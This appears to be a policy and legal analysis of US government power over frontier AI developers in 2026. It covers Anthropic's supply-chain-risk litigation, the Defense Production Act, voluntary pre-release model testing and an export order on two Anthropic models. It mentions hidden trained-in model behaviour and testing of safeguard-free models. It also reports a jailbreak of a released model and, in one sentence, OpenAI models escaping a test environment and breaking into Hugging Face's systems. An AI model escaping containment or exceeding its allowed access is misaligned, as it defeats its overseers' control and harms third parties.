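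The majority also excused the lack of advance notice, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision, and it rejected the retaliation claim.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply-chain risk, but that was the majority's position, so its summary is almost certainly missing the word "not".

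On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel, or the full court, to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice rules, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own decisions on due process, and that the judges had ignored direct evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on November 18. It said the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

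On November 20, before the full court had ruled, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they show that a panel's ruling for the government can be short-lived.

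### Why the courts reached opposite results

Different wording in the two laws explains part of the split. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, while the D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether "any person" might "manipulate" one. Congress evidently wanted the newer law to cover more suppliers, which supports the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. The phrase would then cover only hostile acts, and Anthropic would have a good argument under both laws.

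The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Both reached well beyond military systems and were accompanied by insults, which made them easy to see as punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a formal finding about the department's own purchases, an area where courts usually defer to the government.

Neither difference fully explains the conflict over the Constitution. The same secretary made both findings on the same day, after the same dispute, and the First Amendment applies equally to each. The disagreement over notice is even sharper. In *Hesai* the D.C. Circuit said it could not presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference, yet five weeks later the panel concluded that it would have made none for Anthropic. The panel may have been thinking of Anthropic's months of talks with officials, but those talks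 were about contract terms, and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute became public.

The judges also disagree about how to treat a danger that nobody has observed. A developer could in principle train a model to have a hidden behavior that the customer's tests would miss, but the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier in this respect than any other company's. Anthropic stands out because it told the department which uses it would not support. The majority thinks a supplier that declares limits is more likely to act on them, while Lin thinks stating them openly is no sign that it would sabotage anything. Her view fits the evidence better, because the government could show the court no sign of tampering from its own audit. The majority's view depends more on how much benefit of the doubt judges should give a defense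 secretary in wartime.

### What contractors may do now

Lin's ruling removed the section 3252 finding and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and it stopped agencies from carrying out the president's order. Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude, and defense contractors can use it for commercial work or for other federal customers. The section 4713 finding remains in effect. It prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, as MeriTalk reported when the appeals court first refused to suspend it. No court has required the Department of Defense itself to use Claude.

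The difficult cases lie between these two. For example, a contractor might use an ordinary Claude subscription to help write software that it delivers to the military. During the injunction proceedings, the Justice Department told the California court that the designation did not prohibit this. According to a legal update on Mondaq, the Justice Department also said the designation would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a specific defense project. The Pentagon could still forbid such use through its instructions to contractors.

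Those assurances concerned section 3252, and nothing shows that the government has extended them to section 4713, so a contractor that relies on them is taking a risk. The contractor's own contract may also contain the prohibition, because the March 5 order required officials to insert it into defense contracts. The safer course is to keep Claude out of defense work unless the contracting officer has approved it in writing.

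### Commercial effects

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These are the company's own figures and forecasts, though the government offered no evidence against them.

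In a brief supporting Anthropic, trade associations for government contractors described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Some of their members faced the cost of rebuilding products that already contained Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its own contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers argued in California that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended.

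The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight, because the growth came after her injunction had blocked the measures. But her injunction never covered the section 4713 finding, which stayed in effect while Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled. This suggests that losing defense contracts alone did the company limited harm. The forecast of billions in losses depended mostly on the wider ban, which would have made every military contractor choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

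## The Defense Production Act and orders that must be filled first

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make a company accept an order and fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. The government can use this power when it needs a company's product and excluding the company would not help. No other US law comes closer to giving the government a right of priority over a frontier model. The Department of Defense threatened to use the Act against Anthropic before it moved to exclude the company.

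### How a rated order works

The Act's main power is in section 101 (50 U.S.C. 4511), which lets the president require that contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others. He may also require any company he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it. An order that carries this priority is called a rated order.

Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegates this power to six departments, divided by subject, according to an Agriculture Department rule reproduced by Lexaris. Some subjects go to specific departments, such as health resources to the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Commerce Department covers the rest. AI models and data centers would most naturally fall to Commerce, whose rules are in 15 CFR part 700. Commerce has authorized the Department of Defense and several other agencies to place rated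 orders themselves. An agency can do so only after the Defense, Energy or Homeland Security department has found in writing that the program behind the order promotes the national defense.

Priority orders are rated either DO or DX. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules, a DO order comes before every unrated order, and a DX order comes before DO and unrated orders. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can assign a program the DX rating.

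The Department of Commerce (2025) sets out the procedure in a guide for companies. A rated order must state its rating and a delivery date, carry a signature, and certify that it is for national defense. If any of these is missing, the order is unrated. A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order, though Commerce's rules allow much shorter deadlines in emergencies.

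A company in the United States must normally accept a rated order, whatever other orders it has already taken. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, but it cannot give existing unrated orders as the reason for the delay. It may refuse the order altogether in a few cases, two of which matter for AI. It may refuse if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform.

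Once a company accepts a rated order, it must reschedule any unrated work that conflicts with it. It must also pass the rating on to the US suppliers it needs to fill the order. A developer that rents its servers would therefore have to place a rated order with its cloud provider, which might then have to displace customers who have never dealt with the developer. The rules do not apply outside the United States, so they would not cover a data center abroad.

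Under section 103 of the Act, anyone who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the possible prison term for executives is a greater deterrent. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

In return, section 707 prevents anyone, including the company's other customers, from holding it liable for damages "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rated order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Commerce warns that this protection does not cover a company that gives priority to an order lacking one of the required elements. In 1976, however, a federal appeals court held that the Act could excuse delays caused by the government's informal requests for priority. Eastern Air Lines had sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam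 War. A developer that put the government first after a phone call could cite that case in its defense, but a properly rated order would be safer.

### An example with 100 units of capacity

Suppose a provider can run 100 units of AI work at once. Businesses have contracts for 70 units, and the other 30 serve the public. An agency then places a DO order for 40 units. The provider must fill the order, which leaves 60 units for customers who were using 100.

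The Act does not rank these customers, so the provider decides who loses, within the limits of its contracts.

| How the provider shares the remaining 60 units | Businesses get | The public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Business contracts first | 60 (10 short) | 0 |
| The same percentage cut for everyone | 42 (28 short) | 18 (12 short) |
| The public first | 30 (40 short) | 30 |

A provider would probably serve business contracts first, because they are more likely to promise a fixed amount of service. Businesses would then be 10 units short, and the public would get nothing. Section 707 should protect the provider from claims over those 10 units. If the provider served the public first, businesses could argue that 30 of their 40 missing units resulted from the provider's own choice, and the protection would be less certain.

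If another agency then placed a DX order for 80 units, that order would get all 80, the DO order would get the remaining 20, and other customers would get nothing. A provider with separate chips for training new models could reduce all of these cuts by moving some of those chips to serving customers, but its research would slow down.

The example concerns computing capacity because that is the scarce resource. A developer can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, so a government that wants an ordinary account for a released model seldom needs to displace other customers. Priority matters when an agency wants to run a model on a large scale during a capacity shortage.

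The Act is less useful for getting a model before its release. A developer could argue that an unreleased model is an item it does not supply. Commerce's rules also let a company refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The government could answer that the developer already sells access to its models and that the new one is just the latest version, but no court has decided the question.

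No rated order for a frontier model, or for the computing capacity to run one, is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the government does not publish a list of rated orders. The Department of Defense routinely rates many of its contracts, and the standard federal form for buying commercial products has a box for marking a contract as rated. A redacted AI contract could therefore carry a DO rating that nobody has yet needed to enforce.

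### Allocation, funding and information

Rated orders are one of several powers in the Act. Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, or decide how a whole supply is shared out. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), Commerce can use this power to make a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, direct it to take or avoid a particular action, or limit how much of something a user may have. In the example, Commerce could tell the provider to keep 40 units free before any agency had ordered them.

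Allocation, which means controlling the general distribution of a material in the market, is harder to justify than a single order. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The text of section 101(b) requires these findings only for controlling general distribution, so an agency that wants 40 units from one provider does not have to show a national shortage. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) departs from that text by describing the findings as a condition of every use of the priority power.

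Title III of the Act lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production. The Department of Defense asked for about $30.4 billion for this work in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the administration used these powers in October 2026 to support fuel refining. The government could offer a company similar support to build a data center and attach conditions to it, but the company could decline. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor.

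Section 705 also lets the government require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to administer the Act or study the country's industrial base. President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, this rule applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

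Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, with reports due every quarter, but never made it final. Critics objected that Congress wrote section 705 for studying industrial capacity, not for supervising the safety of commercial software. Supporters replied that the government could not plan for defense without knowing what the models could do. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before any court had settled the question. The reporting duty had given officials early knowledge of models, but no right to use or block one.

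### In force until December 11, 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. It lapsed from October to November 2025, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and extended it again in December 2025, to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

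Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a temporary spending law, most recently extended the Act by moving its expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Act is therefore in force in early December 2026, with days left to run.

Congress had not agreed on a new spending law by December 3 (The Rio Times, 2026, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*). The administration has reportedly suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats prefer February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A funding extension would not by itself renew the Defense Production Act. Congress would have to add a separate clause, as it did in September, or use another bill, such as the annual defense bill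 that renewed the Act a year earlier.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that would remain in force if the rest of the Act lapsed. They include the protection from customers' claims but not the power to place rated orders. The Department of Defense would still have an older power, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, to demand prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. A model that a company runs on its own servers for many customers fits that description poorly.

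H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, but would allow priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on April 15, 2026. The Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August. The new condition might restrain a president less than it seems to, because dozens of national emergencies are already in effect and he can declare another, though he would still have to connect the order to one of them.

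### The threat against Anthropic

In his February 2026 statement refusing the department's terms, Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to invoke the Act to force the removal of Anthropic's safeguards. He called this inconsistent with the threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because invoking the Act treated Claude as essential to national security, while the designation treated the company as a danger to it.

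News organizations also reported the threat after the February 24 meeting, citing people familiar with the talks, but they differed on its purpose. Axios wrote that the aim was to force Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs, which suggests a changed model. The Associated Press wrote that it was to give the military wider authority to use the company's products without its approval, which suggests the same model without the contract limits. The department's public ultimatum two days after the meeting mentioned only the supply-chain designation and an end to the partnership.

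The department chose the designation instead, and no rated order to Anthropic has become public. An order would have been awkward for the government's later court case, in which it argued that relying on Claude was dangerous. An official can, without contradiction, believe that the military needs a product and distrust its maker, but it would be hard to explain why the government should order a company to retrain a model that the company might sabotage.

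### Would priority cover a model without safeguards?

The answer depends on whether the government wants the existing model without the usage policy or wants Anthropic to train a new version that refuses less.

#### Dropping the usage policy

This is the government's better case because dropping the policy requires no engineering. The product already exists, the department has used it, and the Act lets the president require a company to accept an order. If a supplier could set any condition it liked, it could avoid any order by setting one the government would never accept.

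Anthropic's best reply is the exception for a buyer who will not meet "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Its commercial customers accept a usage policy, so it could say it was offering the department its ordinary terms. The Act's ban on discrimination supports this, because it requires a company to treat rated orders like comparable unrated ones but does not require better treatment. The government could answer that "terms of sale" covers matters such as price and credit, not what the buyer does afterward. It could add that Anthropic had negotiated special terms for national security customers, so its terms were not fixed.

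Both readings are plausible. The exception comes from Commerce's rules rather than the Act, so Commerce could try to narrow it before the government placed an order.

#### Retraining the model

The government would have a harder time ordering a new version. Anthropic could argue that the order falls within the exception for items a company does not supply, because it does not supply a Claude without trained-in limits. It could also argue that the priority power lets the government decide who is served first, but not what a company invents. Since the Act excludes employment contracts, the government could not use it to make individual engineers do the work, and some might resign.

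The government has a serious answer in the wording of section 101. The test is whether the president finds a company "capable" of performing the contract, not whether the company already sells the product. Two precedents support reading the word broadly. In the 1960s chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange under contracts backed by the Act, using a formula the military prescribed. Its two ingredients were already on sale, but the mixture was the military's own. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to require General Motors to make ventilators, which it did not normally produce. GM was already preparing to make them with a partner, so no court tested the order.

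Officials could also point to Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained for national security customers, as evidence that the company already performs the service of adapting a model to their needs. The outcome might then depend on how broadly a judge defines that service. Anthropic adapts models for classified work, but it has refused to remove limits that it has always kept, so an order to remove them looks more like a demand for a new product.

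Veterans also sued the companies that had supplied Agent Orange under government contracts. The companies settled and then asked the government to repay them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to, because section 707 gives a company a defense against claims but does not require the government to cover its costs. A developer forced to supply a model with fewer safeguards could face similar lawsuits over harm to third parties and would have to pay for its own defense.

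#### The free-speech arguments

Anthropic could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Several appeals courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be expressive, and a developer makes comparable choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests. Apple argued in 2016 that compelled code was compelled speech, after a judge ordered it to write software that would disable security features on a dead attacker's iPhone. The government got into the phone another way and withdrew its request, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

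The government would reply that it was buying a tool, and that nobody would mistake a classified model's output for Anthropic's opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to admit military recruiters, because the law regulated what schools did, not what they said. Judges are also unsure whether a model's output counts as speech. In 2025, early in a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the company's chatbot output was protected.

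The speech argument is stronger against an order to retrain the model than against an order to drop a contract term, because retraining would make Anthropic's staff write something they object to. The argument is weaker when the model's output is a practical instruction, such as a list of targets. When Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, she protected the company's public criticism of the government but did not decide whether a model's design is speech.

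These arguments suggest that the Act gives the government a strong claim to computing capacity for an existing model, a debatable claim to that model without its contract limits, and a weak claim to a retrained version. A threat to use the Act can still work when the legal claim is doubtful, because a company that willfully refuses an order risks criminal penalties if it is wrong about the law, and a court may need months to decide.

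### First call for American chip buyers

The GAIN AI Act would have created a different kind of priority, giving American buyers first access to advanced AI chips, the hardware that trains and runs models. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed it in 2025, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill that October. A company seeking a license to export these chips to China or certain other countries would first have had to offer them to American buyers and certify that no American orders were waiting and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms.

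The Defense Production Act puts the government's needs first, while the GAIN AI Act would have favored any American buyer, including a startup or a university. The GAIN AI Act would have applied only when a seller wanted to export to a listed country, so a chipmaker that sold nothing there would have had no new duty and could still have chosen among its American customers. The largest cloud companies might therefore have bought most of the chips that the bill kept in the United States.

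Supporters saw the bill as a way to stop Chinese buyers from getting scarce chips while Americans waited. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it and denied that its foreign sales deprived American customers of chips. Congress left the bill out of the final defense law in December 2025.

The president may already be able to do something similar through the allocation power. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to stop exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves abroad until it had decided whether the country needed them. Such an order for chips would require the findings about scarcity and national defense in section 101(b) and would let officials decide which American buyers came first.

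## Government testing before release

A company could resist a rated order for an unreleased model by arguing that it does not yet supply that model. The US government has mostly obtained unreleased models by asking. Since 2024, developers have agreed to let federal evaluators test models before release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a second route, led by security agencies. Neither gives the government legal power to stop a release.

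### Agreements with five developers

The testing began at the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in the Commerce Department under its 2023 order on AI. The institute announced its first research and testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center seemed likely to shift from safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but its staff kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

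On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the older agreements had also been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

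CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in one letter both that Fall had resigned and that the White House had ousted him. NIST's director then became CAISI's acting director. Trump later ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

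### What evaluators receive and what follows

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. If the public version refuses an evaluator's request to write an attack program, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked on that attempt, but not whether the model could have written the program. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model after getting around its safeguards or stealing its weights. To judge the risk, evaluators need to know both how capable the model is and how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

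NIST says the tests cover capabilities and risks related to national security. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies can take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists, gives regular feedback. A joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026 gives some idea of the results. In a passage Khanna quotes, the two institutes found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or conduct offensive cyber operations.

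By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The total appears to include tests of models that were already released, so the number of pre-release tests is smaller. Some of the models were still unreleased, though not necessarily because of the testing, since developers also keep models in-house for their own reasons.

A developer does not have to act on a finding, and NIST calls any resulting product improvements "voluntary".

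Publishing test results could put pressure on a developer that ignored a warning, but the administration has restricted publication. In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new order. The report, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, added that CAISI would probably continue its evaluations internally. On June 30 Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to allow CAISI's research to be published where possible, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The Kimi K3 assessment still came out in July, but Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

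### The text of Executive Order 14409

In May the national cyber director's office briefed companies on a draft order under which they would share models with the government up to 90 days before public release, according to the technology news site The Information. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on June 2 reduced the maximum to 30 days.

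#### Which models it covers

The White House order defines a "covered frontier model" by its ability to attack or defend computer systems. Section 3 directs the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defense officials.

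A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only ordinary hacking skills would therefore fall outside the definition. Developers also can't easily plan around the threshold, because officials share the assessments only "as appropriate", but the order lets them ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.

Section 3 of the order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before that report.

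#### How early the government gets access

The 30-day period ends when other trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. News reports often incorrectly describe it as the 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give partners access on September 1 and the public access on October 1, the government could have the model from August 2, 60 days before the public.

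The order sets a maximum of thirty days and no minimum. It also calls for rules on how the government may use the model during this time, and on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but it leaves them to a separate framework. The rules on use should determine whether an agency may use the model for its own work or only test it.

#### What "voluntary" means

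A developer can decline to take part without violating the order, and section 3 disclaims any licensing requirement. According to Just Security, the president could lawfully have imposed such a requirement only under an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one passed by Congress.

The order's promise limits only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed it. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer would need to rely on a contract or another law to sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

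### The August framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the framework. On August 3 a White House official announced that the agencies had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

Staff from the White House and the companies met the next day to review the document. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, and the companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) adds Microsoft and several smaller companies. The White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according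 to Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026).

Outsiders know of the framework's contents only through unnamed people briefed on the meetings. On August 4, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's definition leaves out. One person later told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

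The framework excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Officials from several agencies would review each closed model. The government would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review.

Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a large concession, because companies use unreleased models for their own research and engineering. It could also mean government employees. That reading fits the order better, since it requires protection against insider risk when the government has access, but the reported wording does not make clear which reading is correct.

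| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies in charge | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA design it; several agencies review models |
| Models | Those of developers with agreements | Closed models that the government considers advanced and risky |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access |
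| Subject | National security capabilities and risks | Cyber capabilities in the order; possibly more in the framework |
| Legal power to block a release | None | None |

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public versions as possible. This makes sense because test results for an early version may not apply to the product people eventually use. But reviewing a nearly finished model comes too late to prevent harm during its development. In July, for example, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

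Axios found that the framework included no process for reporting such incidents publicly. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten recommended practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices include notifying the government, but they are also voluntary.

### The argument over secrecy

The White House has given little explanation for keeping the framework private. The order classifies the cyber benchmarks but not the framework, and it does not require publication. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified, but did not describe any danger in publishing the framework.

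There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret. A published test could show adversaries which attacks worry the government most, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Neither concern applies to procedural details such as which office a company should contact, how long a review lasts or how the company can challenge a result.

The critics' main request is that Trump publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Twenty-eight organizations, including the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, made this request in a September 9 letter to him, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that he might need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies'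 models.

Smaller developers don't know how being left out of government testing will affect them. Nolan reports that companies that publish weights don't know whether they may submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Being left out could also help smaller developers, because they would face fewer obstacles while catching up with the leaders. Which effect is larger depends on whether buyers come to treat government review as a mark of quality, and there is no evidence yet that they do.

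The same exclusion covers many of the Chinese models that worry officials most. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, said the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied in effect that the framework was never meant for them, because it relies on developers' cooperation before release. This is a fair defense of a testing program, but American closed developers still face reviews that their Chinese competitors avoid. A review of at most 30 days is a small burden, though, if it stays voluntary.

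Lawmakers objected to both the arrangement and its secrecy. In the August 3 *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators asked six senior officials what standards and legal powers the administration would use to restrict a model, and how a company could present its own evidence or appeal. They also asked whether officials were informally asking companies to modify models under threat of export controls. The senators argued that unpredictable decisions would push customers toward Chinese models, and that a rigorous process needed a statute. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge whose decisions the public could question.

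The document was still private in mid-October, as Conner noted.

### Has testing changed or delayed a release?

The agreements and the order formally give the government a right to examine a model, but no power to block its release until the developer satisfies officials. Whether the government can block a release in practice depends on what happens when it objects.

There is little public evidence that test results affect releases. NIST gave no example of a product being improved or a launch being postponed after a test. According to Forlini, Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July. Forlini mentions no delay.

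GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a delay. OpenAI showed officials what the model could do, then held back general release from June 26 to July 9 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress treats the administration's reported "green light" on July 8 as a formal approval. The case shows that early knowledge of a model can lead officials to request a delay and the company to agree. Neither side has published a test result, so it is unclear whether one prompted the request.

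The export order against Anthropic's models is weaker evidence about testing before release, because it came after one of them, Fable 5, was already public. But it may have changed how developers respond to a warning, since they now know that the Commerce Department has another way to restrict their models. A person familiar with the framework discussions told Axios that companies take part because they want to be in the government's "good graces". A company with that motive might delay a launch after a private conversation, with no formal decision for a court to review.

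Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, one of the five who signed the August letter, had already proposed in July that testing before deployment be mandatory (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

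## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

Federal testers cannot stop a release, but the Commerce Department forced two models offline after they had come out. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. It was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

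### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected.

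Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

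Accounts of what happened on June 12 conflict. The Miami Herald reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, a critical blog post, relays Anthropic's version, in which officials called at 1:30 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not describe the threat. The post also quotes a White House official who told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate. The Decoder reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. In all of these accounts, officials issued the order after an informal demand had failed. Anthropic had shut down access by 10 p.m.

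### What the letter required

The administration did not publish the order, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the Bloomberg text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

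Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), is part of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces under that act. It lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

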